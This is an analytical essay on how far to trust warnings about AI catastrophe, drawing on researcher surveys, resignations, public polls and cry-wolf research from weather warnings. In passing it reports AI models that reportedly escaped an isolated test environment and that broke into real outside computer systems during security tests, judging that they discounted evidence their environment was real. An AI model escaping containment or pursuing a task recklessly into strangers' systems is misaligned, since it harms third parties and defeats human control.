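Alexander's first reply depends on what researchers outside the companies think, and two large surveys seem to disagree. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London (UCL) study with 4,260 responses, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that only 3.4 percent of answers to the main open question named existential risk. Both surveys date from 2024, so a change in opinion over time cannot explain the gap.

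Grace named the danger and asked how likely it was. The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people write whatever they liked, which shows what comes to mind first when nobody has mentioned the danger. Somebody can consistently answer 10 percent to the first question and "fake news" to the second, because people can think a serious danger is possible and still worry more about something else.

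The 3.4 percent also excludes worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will do what people want. The UCL researchers sorted the 3,718 usable answers into about fifty categories and counted those worries separately, at 4.0 percent. Together the two categories come to at most 7.4 percent, about level with jobs (7.1) and still behind malicious use (10.6), misuse (9.9) and misinformation (8.8). Some people who wrote "malicious use" may have had engineered pathogens in mind and others ordinary crime.

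Even so, the low figure is a reason to be cautious about Grace's high one. If most researchers expected a 10% chance of catastrophe in the way they judge everyday risks, more of them would probably have mentioned it. An answer of 10% may partly mean "I can't rule it out". The UCL team objects that Grace's approach treats researchers as forecasters, hides their uncertainty and comes from an organisation that focuses on existential risk. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich similarly complains that the questions presuppose the danger. Grace has defended her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey.

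Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded and who chooses to answer it. In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, 1,321 researchers answered one version of the extinction question. Their median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version to people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard, and their mean before the event was 50.5 percent. The changed wording and the two years in between account for some of that difference, but self-selection probably accounts for a lot. Self-selection was also a problem for the UCL survey, which invited 99,516 authors and analysed responses from about 4 percent of them.

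Researchers' lack of concern is also hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a smaller survey published in 2025, found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety concepts, and that the least concerned knew the least. Reading the arguments might make them worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to read the arguments.

The evidence mostly supports Alexander's claim that researchers outside AI companies worry as much as those inside them. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the UCL answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Industry researchers were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their main concern. Ordinary industry researchers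 are therefore not spreading alarm on their employers' behalf. But few of them work at the handful of companies that issue the warnings, so the survey cannot rule out that those companies are different. The surveys also leave open how worried either group is.

### What the warnings cost

The table below ranks warnings from AI companies and their employees by how much the sender lost or risked by giving them, from least to most. The order is a judgement, and it mixes losses to firms with losses to individuals.

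| Act | What it cost the sender | What the sender could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by Clark and Amodei | Criticism, including from the White House | Attention, recruits, influence over rules |
| Staff letter on pacing, July 2026 | Little, since company leaders signed too | A slowdown that also binds rivals |
| Statements in securities filings | Legal liability if false | Protection from suits over hidden risks |
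| Disclosure of the companies' own security incidents, 2026 | Embarrassment and perhaps customers | Credit for frankness |
| Resignations | Salary and shares, sometimes worth millions | Publicity and a new career |

Publishing an essay carries little risk, although critics can quote it later. The staff letter had more than 1,100 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped an isolated test environment. A junior employee who signs alongside Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist runs little risk of dismissal. The signatures are also not independent warnings, because the signers work together and had heard about the same escape. The letter does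 show that fear of losing control of AI extends well beyond a few executives with products to sell.

Specific admissions in securities filings deserve more weight than general warnings, because lawyers would recommend the general warnings in any case, while a false statement about the company's own affairs can lead to a lawsuit. In an amended filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. An essay wouldn't have to be that precise. But the admission isn't clearly against Anthropic's interest, since investors may welcome the news that progress is about to speed up.

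The companies' reports of their own security incidents come closer to real admissions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's AI agents intruded on other organisations' computer systems in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

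No customer wants a product that breaks into strangers' computers, so the theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising explains these reports poorly. The organisations that suffered the intrusions can also check the reports against their own records, so the companies' motives matter less. However, a company may confess because it expects the victim to talk. The incidents also support only part of the larger warning. They show models competently doing harm that nobody asked for, but a break-in during a botched test is far from a permanent loss of human control.

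Resignations cost individuals the most. By Alexander's account, Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Shares in an AI company are worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe before he can enjoy them, so a person who believes his own warning gives up less by leaving than someone who only pretends to believe it.

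Coxon's resignation is evidence only of what he believed. He had spent three years on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. That gave him a good view of how quickly the models were improving, but it less obviously helped him judge whether anyone could control them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on that problem, backed Coxon publicly. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Hubinger did not resign, but he criticised his own employer on the subject he knows best, which arguably makes his statement better evidence than the resignation that prompted it.

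### Why Coxon reached so many people

Coxon's warning was not new, and more senior people had given it before him. Lichtenberg compares the attention they received.

| Who left | Company | When | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | May 2023 | A *New York Times* interview; no comparable count |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
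| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million views within days |

Hinton was about to win a Nobel Prize, while Coxon was almost unknown. If better sources reached more people, the order would be very different.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry, mostly because of data centres. In February and March 2026 opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition, and by September 77 percent of people in one poll were worried about rises in electricity rates. People who resent AI companies over their electricity bills may be more receptive to warnings that those companies are endangering everyone. The explanation fits Coxon's case well but fits the others less well. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got about a sixth as many views as Leike had two years earlier, when data centres were barely a political issue.

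Support from colleagues may have helped. Besides Hubinger, two safety researchers at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's account, one of them calling it "broadly accurate". Their support came after the first post, so it is a better explanation for why the story lasted than for why it took off. The summer's security incidents had also given people something concrete to connect with the warning, which Hinton's audience in 2023 lacked.

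Lichtenberg also suggests an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it more. An early post may pass some threshold of visibility because of luck or an algorithm, while an equally good one goes unnoticed. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's 100 million views are not evidence that he was more right than Sharma. The view count also doesn't show how many people he reached or how many of them agreed with him.

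This complicates advice to potential whistleblowers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that quitting a major AI company while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's resignation did bring responses from politicians of both American parties within about 48 hours, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". But anyone judging the method by Sharma's results in the spring would have concluded that it hardly works.

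### Warning while racing

On 18 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself. Nobel and Turing prize winners were among those who signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary.

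In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes how an outsider naturally reacts on learning that the people building AI sincerely believe they might destroy the world and are still going at full speed. The outsider asks whether this is "some kind of death cult". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", a strategy under which employees who think their company is reckless should leave and tell the world why. Scott Alexander, the Scott of the title, supports a global pause but opposes making SURA the main strategy. He wants to preserve a fallback in which the more careful companies get ahead, use their lead to make AI safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

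Buterin answers that this is equivalent to the openly domineering version, in which the good side has to build the dangerous technology before the bad side does. His point about conduct also explains why racing is poor evidence of what a company believes. Suppose a listener is 80 percent confident that a company's leaders mean their warnings, and thinks that insincere leaders would race 95 percent of the time. If half of sincere leaders would also race, because they accept the argument about rivals, then seeing the company race should lower the listener's confidence to about 68 percent. If 90 percent of sincere leaders would race, it should fall only to about 79 percent. The dispute is largely about how many sincere leaders would race, and anyone who finds the argument about rivals absurd will tend to suspect the people who rely on it.

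Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to stop even if its competitors did not matters more than the racing itself. Keeping that commitment would have required a large sacrifice, so it would have distinguished a company that believed its warnings from one that only claimed to. By dropping it, Anthropic lost a way to prove its sincerity, though a sincere company might also have dropped it for fear of handing the lead to others.

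When a company's conduct conflicts with its warnings, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. A doctor who smokes may still be right that smoking kills. The signatories of the November statement ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The safety researchers presumably think Anthropic should act on its warnings, while the others presumably think it should stop issuing them. Mowshowitz takes the first view, that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. The hypocrisy charge gives recipients a reason to rely less on a company's promises about its own behaviour, but a much weaker reason to think its technology is safe.

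### Distrusting the sender and fearing the danger

Many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and still worry about AI, which is evidence against the idea that suspicion of the companies leads people to dismiss the danger. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two shares add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of respondents must have given both answers.

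This combination could have several causes. People may have learned of the danger from Hinton, films or news of the break-ins rather than from the executives. Distrust may also increase the fear, because a powerful technology is more frightening when the people who control it seem reckless or greedy. And people who distrust company leaders may be discounting the leaders' reassurances more than their warnings, which would be sensible, as it was with the dam's owner.

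The poll does not rule out motive discounting. A person who thought the chance was one in a thousand might still say they were "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen. Nobody asked how much the respondents would have worried if the same warnings had come from a neutral sender. Finding out would require an experiment that gave some people a warning from a chief executive and others the identical text from a university.

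Hendrix's comparison of five polls from 2026 shows how much wording matters. The share of Americans who said that AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55 to 77 percent. Both extremes come from the second half of September: Quinnipiac got 77 percent with a question that mentioned stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS News left that phrase out and got 55 percent. Fox News had already found a 59 percent majority in January, long before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings cannot have created the unease.

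They may not have added much to it either. In late September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question is about daily life rather than extinction, but it is one of the few that a pollster asked both before and after the most widely read AI warning so far.

Quinnipiac also found that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People who distrust the companies' leaders can agree on outside checks, whether they suspect those leaders of exaggerating the danger or hiding it.

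## What false alarms do to later warnings

People who trust a sender's motives may still ignore a warning if the last few came to nothing. The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond less to a warning because earlier ones were, or seemed to be, false alarms. In the fable, the villagers lose their sheep because they ignore a true warning, but the boy's earlier false alarms had given them reason to doubt him. How much a listener should learn from a false alarm depends on how often a good warner would be wrong.

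### Why good warners are usually wrong

The watchman who called out in one quiet week in ten was wrong about ten times out of eleven, and a more selective detector is still usually wrong. Suppose an event comes in 1 percent of weeks, as the attacks did, and a detector goes off in 90 percent of those weeks and 5 percent of quiet ones. Over 10,000 weeks, it goes off in 90 of the 100 weeks with an event and 495 of the 9,900 quiet weeks, so only about 15 percent of its 585 warnings are right.

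This is a good detector. Its likelihood ratio is 18, twice the dam inspector's, and each warning raises the chance of the event from 1 percent to 15 percent. But 85 percent of its warnings are false. Forecasters call this figure the *false-alarm ratio*, and people easily confuse it with the 5 percent of quiet weeks in which the detector goes off. If the event were ten times rarer, the detector would still go off in 5 percent of quiet weeks, but less than 2 percent of its warnings would be correct.

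A run of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence against a warner than it seems. Any five warnings from this detector have a 43 percent chance of all being false, so a listener who gives up after five false alarms will often be giving up on a good detector. Someone who already knew the detector's figures would have no reason to change their response after a false alarm. Most listeners don't know them, so they learn a little about the warner from each false alarm, as the mayor did with her new adviser. But a fair estimate must also include the weeks without a warning, and few people remember the 9,405 weeks in which the detector correctly gave none.

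Requiring stronger evidence before the detector goes off would reduce false alarms but increase misses. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a doctoral dissertation by LeClerc (2014), included this trade-off in an experiment. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 simulated winter nights, 18 of which reached freezing. Salting cost 1,000 dollars, and not salting before a freeze cost 5,000. A computer program advised most participants to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which differed between groups.

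| Program advises salting at | Warnings | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Total cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest threshold for the town is 20 percent, as the cost-loss rule predicts, even though nearly two in three of its warnings are false. Reducing the share of false warnings to 53 percent would mean missing 11 of the 18 freezes.

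### Shocks, alarms and icy roads

In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect by threatening people with electric shocks and then cancelling the threat. Warnings called A, B and C led up to the threatened shock. After a cancellation, the next threat frightened people less and they did less to protect themselves. The two effects went together so closely that Breznitz designed a further experiment to separate them. He had also noticed that most people who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began, although they had three minutes to act, and people who act that early will often find that they didn't need to.

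Workplace alarms go off far more often than experimenters threaten volunteers with shocks. LeClerc's review of this research cites experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in which some people responded to an alarm about as often as it was right. If it was right 15 percent of the time, they responded about 15 percent of the time.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor policy when all the alarms look alike. Suppose that responding costs $1, ignoring a real event costs $100, and 15 alarms in every 100 are real. Responding to all 100 costs $100, and ignoring them all costs $1,500. Responding to a random 15 percent has an expected cost of $1,290, because it misses most of the real events. By the cost-loss rule, the cheapest policy is always to respond to every such alarm or to none. Bliss and his colleagues also found people who did one or the other, which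 is reasonable if they choose the right one.

The road-salting experiment tested whether false alarms change decisions as well as reactions. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports that very high and very low false-alarm ratios both led to worse decisions. Among participants who received only the forecast and the advice, the expected cost of their choices was $1,084 a night for those with the most false alarms and $1,050 for those whose program used the 20 percent threshold. The expected cost was also $1,084 for a comparison group that received no advice.

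Distrust caused by false alarms may not explain all of this. Salting at a 10 percent chance of freezing was a bad choice at those prices, so participants were right to ignore some of the advice. The group with the fewest false alarms also followed the advice less than the two middle groups did, perhaps because they had watched the program miss so many freezes. The experiment compared false-alarm ratios only between 53 and 68 percent, so it provides little evidence about a warner who is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

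### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other factors, they found that a ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries.

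That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked whether they had done anything to protect themselves. People in counties with higher official false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The study's coefficients imply that a ratio ten points higher went with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

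Their respondents were mostly unaware of these ratios. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), almost 65 percent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although the official ratio in most of the areas was over 50 percent. These ratings did not significantly predict whether respondents acted.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people online in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect*. On average, respondents estimated that 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, while the actual figure for their counties was about 87 percent. Their estimates were uncorrelated with the actual figure, which also did not predict whether they said they had acted on a past warning. Those who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Lim and colleagues conclude that worries about a complacent public may be overblown.

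### What people count as a false alarm

Residents may not define a false alarm the way the official ratio does. Officially, a warning is false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Nobody announces afterwards that a warning was false, so residents judge for themselves. A resident may call a warning false because the tornado missed his street, or think it was right because he saw a funnel cloud that never reached the ground.

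When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few of those accused forecasters of lying. Some thought the term meant a siren test, and about 2 percent said there was no such thing. People who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer. How common people think false alarms are therefore depends partly on their trust in forecasters, and probably also on how much attention they pay. People who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often, which could explain Lim and colleagues' odd result.

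It is harder to explain how the actual ratio could influence people who don't know it. They may learn from experience without keeping count. A woman who has gone down to the cellar for nothing a dozen times may be slower to go next time, even if she can't say how many of the warnings were false. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as having weaker storms or fewer cellars.

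Lim and colleagues found no effect of the actual false alarm ratio, but their measure was so noisy that it could easily have hidden a modest one. Their respondents' counties had received only about 13 warnings each in five years, so one more confirmed tornado would have moved a county's ratio by about eight points. About 30 percent of respondents lived where every warning had been false. Asking people to remember what they did about an earlier tornado adds more noise. The evidence that false alarms reduce protective action is probably a little stronger than the evidence that they don't, but estimates of the effect's size don't deserve much weight.

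*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the official false-alarm ratio may be linked to behaviour. According to *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022), the study found that people in areas with higher ratios perceived more false alarms, trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to respond to a hypothetical warning. This conflicts with the lack of correlation in Lim and colleagues' surveys. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, so forecasters who warn less often to protect their credibility may still lose it.

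Hurricanes give people more time and information to decide what to do. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for two storms, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter's team conducted with 271 people in two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran. The share who evacuated rose from 42 percent for Bertha to 60 percent for Fran, although Bertha had been a false alarm for them. Fran was the stronger storm, so the false alarm may still have kept some people from leaving. But 76 percent made the same choice both times, and only a few of those who said they would stay next time blamed earlier false alarms.

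The orders seem to have carried little authority. Dow's respondents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source more than twice as often as the governor's office. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, less than 2 percent mentioned official orders as a circumstance. Respondents could watch the storm's track for themselves, so a false alarm from the governor didn't have to make them doubt the hurricane threat.

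Residents of Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, could not check their alarm in this way. It has gone off repeatedly although the dam was sound. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". The residents have good reason to doubt the siren, and the next alarm will probably be another malfunction, but evacuating takes only a short drive uphill and could save them from drowning.

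Researchers can also mistake a lack of shelter for complacency about warnings. Demuth and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on 22 January 2017. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, yet the survivors kept following and reassessing the threat. Many had no safe place to shelter. Most of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The interviews cannot show what those who died were thinking, but they suggest that some of the inaction officials blame on false alarms is not caused by disbelief.

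### Alarms that may have prevented the harm

Forecasters can score tornado warnings fairly because a tornado takes the same path whether or not people shelter from it. Many other dangers change in response to a warning, which is why historians still argue over whether Israel's alert of May 1973 was a false alarm.

The best-known civilian case is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many programs would treat the year as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and payrolls might fail, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates. Very little went wrong on the day. Many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm, but many of the engineers who had made the repairs thought their work had prevented the failures.

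The quiet start to 2000 is poor evidence on whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated, because both views would predict it. The repair work provides better evidence. Engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of a system, and when they did, some programs failed. A few faults were also missed. One caused a computer at a Sheffield laboratory to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 were wrongly told that they had a low risk of carrying a child with Down's syndrome. The fault was therefore real, and the serious disagreement is about how much damage it would have done if left unrepaired.

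Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy prepared late for Y2K and spent much less, but had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired. Both arguments have some merit. It may have been cheaper to let minor systems fail and fix them afterwards, but doing the same with a power grid would have been reckless.

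Remembering Y2K as a hoax gives people a reason to trust the next technical warning less, whereas remembering the repairs gives them a reason to trust it more. A warner can reduce this problem by predicting what would happen to anyone who took no precautions, then looking for someone who took none. Investigators could make that comparison after Y2K because thousands of separate organisations had made different choices, but they have nothing to compare when everyone shares a single danger and a single response.

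### Repairing a warner's credibility

Evidence from weather warnings suggests that warning less often, the simplest remedy for false alarms, helps little. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the false-alarm ratio fell from 73 percent in 2011 to 70 percent in 2015, while forecasters detected fewer storms. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that trading detection for fewer false alarms would save few lives, because the gain and the loss are about the same size. LeClerc and Joslyn found that reducing false alarms slightly did not significantly improve compliance or decisions.

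Stating the probability worked better. When the program with the 20 percent threshold also gave the chance of freezing, the expected cost of participants' decisions fell from 1,050 to 991 dollars a night, and they followed the advice more closely. A forecaster who gives a 25 percent chance of frost hasn't obviously made a mistake if the night stays mild. (This protects bad forecasters too, since only a long series of forecasts can show that their 25 percent really means 5.)

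Explaining a yes-or-no warning did not have the same benefit. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants followed the program's advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. Telling them how the program worked, or that following it would give better results in the long run, made no difference.

But showing people probabilities had the opposite effect when the danger was rare and extreme. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 286 participants again managed a town's roads, and on one night the temperature might drop to 0°F (−18°C). A special treatment cost $2,000 and would prevent a $12,000 loss if the extreme cold came, so it was worth buying if the chance of such cold was above one in six. Some participants saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw either the percentage chance of extreme cold or how many times greater the odds were than on a typical winter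 night. The table gives the share of each group that bought the treatment.

| Chance of extreme cold | Worth treating? | Temperature only | With percentage chance | With comparison to a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | Yes | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | Yes | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | Yes | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Participants who saw a 31 percent chance of a very expensive freeze mostly did nothing, and did much worse than those who saw no probability at all. Describing the same risk as "The odds are 13.5 times greater" persuaded nearly everyone to act. This wording also led more people to pay for treatment they didn't need, so it made them more cautious without making them better at judging when caution was worthwhile. Each figure comes from about two dozen students making one decision, but the differences are large. A warning that gives a small probability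 of disaster may be accurate and still leave listeners thinking they can ignore it.

Another remedy is to explain a false alarm afterwards. Breznitz devoted a chapter of *Cry Wolf* to restoring credibility this way, but there is little evidence from outside his laboratory. LeClerc cites research on warning systems for drivers in which people tolerated a false alarm better if they could recognise its cause. That fits the difference between the South Carolina and Carnation cases. South Carolinians could see that the hurricane had turned north, while the people of Carnation learned only that their siren was broken. An honest explanation should therefore restore trust after a near miss, but reduce it if the warning system malfunctioned.

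### Disasters that can happen only once

The rarer an event is, the larger the share of warnings about it that will be false. Nearly every warning of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation will therefore be false, even if the forecasters are excellent, and listeners should expect a long list of failed predictions whether or not the danger is real. They will probably also find it hard to act on a small probability. If students would not buy road treatment at a 31 percent chance of extreme cold, a government may not do much about a 5 percent chance of something that has never happened.

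Tornado warnings keep some of their credibility because about one in four is followed by a tornado. Nobody who warns of a final catastrophe can build such a record. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. A good detector goes off in 5 percent of quiet years, and a broken one goes off at random in 5 percent of all years. After 50 years, each will have given two or three false alarms on average, and there is a 95 percent chance that no catastrophe will have happened to show which one works. Counting false alarms can therefore show that a detector goes off too often, but not whether it responds to the danger at all.

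Acting on a tornado warning is also easier, because sheltering takes only minutes. Many of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they felt relieved when no tornado came. Halting an industry for years is much more expensive, and if nothing happens, the people who paid for it may be angry rather than relieved. Studies of tornado warnings may therefore understate how badly a false alarm about an AI catastrophe would damage trust in later warnings.

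Tornado warnings also come from a single agency and expire within about an hour, while warnings of catastrophe come from many people who use different methods and often give no date. The boy in the fable lost his own credibility, but a listener who dismisses AI researchers because of what engineers said about Y2K is judging one group by another's record, which is reasonable only if the same habits of thought produced both warnings.

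People who warn of a catastrophe that has never happened can sometimes build a track record by predicting smaller events. If an engineer correctly predicts minor leaks in a dam, the town can see that her instruments detect real problems before the dam fails. This helps only if minor leaks and a total collapse have the same causes.

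## The record of past alarms about AI

In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said on a panel that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. He said that companies kept releasing new systems, the world did not end, and people were starting to discount the predictions. His complaint is fair only if the advocates had predicted that those systems would end the world.

### What would count as a false alarm

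Warnings about AI come in at least four kinds, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of warning | Example | When it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | AI will take over AI research by the end of 2027 | The date passes and it hasn't happened |
| Conditional warning | If companies build such systems without safety rules, they will lose control of them | Companies do so and keep control |
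| Probability statement | There is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 | No single outcome can show it, but a long series of forecasts can |
| Precautionary measure | A company withholds a model in case people misuse it | People would not have misused it anyway |

Predictions stated as probabilities are the hardest to prove wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 1 percent. If no catastrophe occurs, the odds that the first forecaster is right rather than the second should fall by only about 9 percent, because the first gave that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent.

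A precaution implies that something might go wrong. That warning can be a false alarm even if the precaution was sensible, like a siren below a dam that turns out to be safe. Critics often judge precautions as if they were predictions, but someone who wants rules for all models above a certain size has not said that every such model will be deadly.

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Newspapers reported that the model was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI then published larger versions in stages. Two graduate students released their own copy of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence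 of misuse.

Critics probably cite the alarm over GPT-2 more often than any other. It was a false alarm, since no wave of fakery followed. But OpenAI was worried about spam and propaganda rather than catastrophe, and it said at the time that it wasn't sure it was right to withhold the full model. Other researchers had to wait nine months for it.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published an essay predicting how AI would develop up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen the chatbot boom, American limits on chip exports to China and the arrival of AI assistants, but he had also expected a flood of AI propaganda from 2024 and rival internets for liberals and conservatives. Even a dated prediction is hard to score if nobody measures the outcome. Kokotajlo first said that he had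 basically missed on propaganda, then that he wasn't sure, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

In the more ambitious pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, but it did not say that this would happen or when.

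No laboratory paused in response to the letter. Companies have since trained many stronger models without a catastrophe, which is some evidence about how dangerous it was to carry on. If one person put the risk of catastrophe from carrying on at 10 percent a year and another put it at 1 percent, three and a half years without one should lower by a little over a quarter the odds that the first was right rather than the second. If the first person had said 50 percent, those odds should fall by about 90 percent. The letter gave no figure, so its 30,000 signers may have held any of these views.

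Critics have a stronger case when they say that some 2023 proposals set their thresholds too low. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, recommended strict controls, including outside audits, for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download. If experts keep naming thresholds that ordinary products pass harmlessly, people will reasonably pay less attention to the next one. This criticism applies less to the pause letter, which proposed using the six months to write safety rules and did not claim that GPT-4's successor would be lethal.

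### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to a dated prediction. It is a detailed story, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone by mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and tried to be as concrete as possible.

*AI 2027* takes its title from the year it considered most likely for the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined as AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. That year was not its median, the date by which it gave AGI an even chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 9 percent in 2029 and 7 percent in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and the chance that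 AGI arrives after 2027 is 77 percent.

Careful readers could have known this from the start. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Within a week, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out that public forecasting sites also showed a peak around 2027 and a median of 2031. But MIRI, which has warned about AI for many years, summarized the scenario in the same commentary as predicting "a strong chance" that everyone would be effectively dead within six years. If a sympathetic specialist read it that way, a busy official could hardly be expected to read it as a probability distribution.

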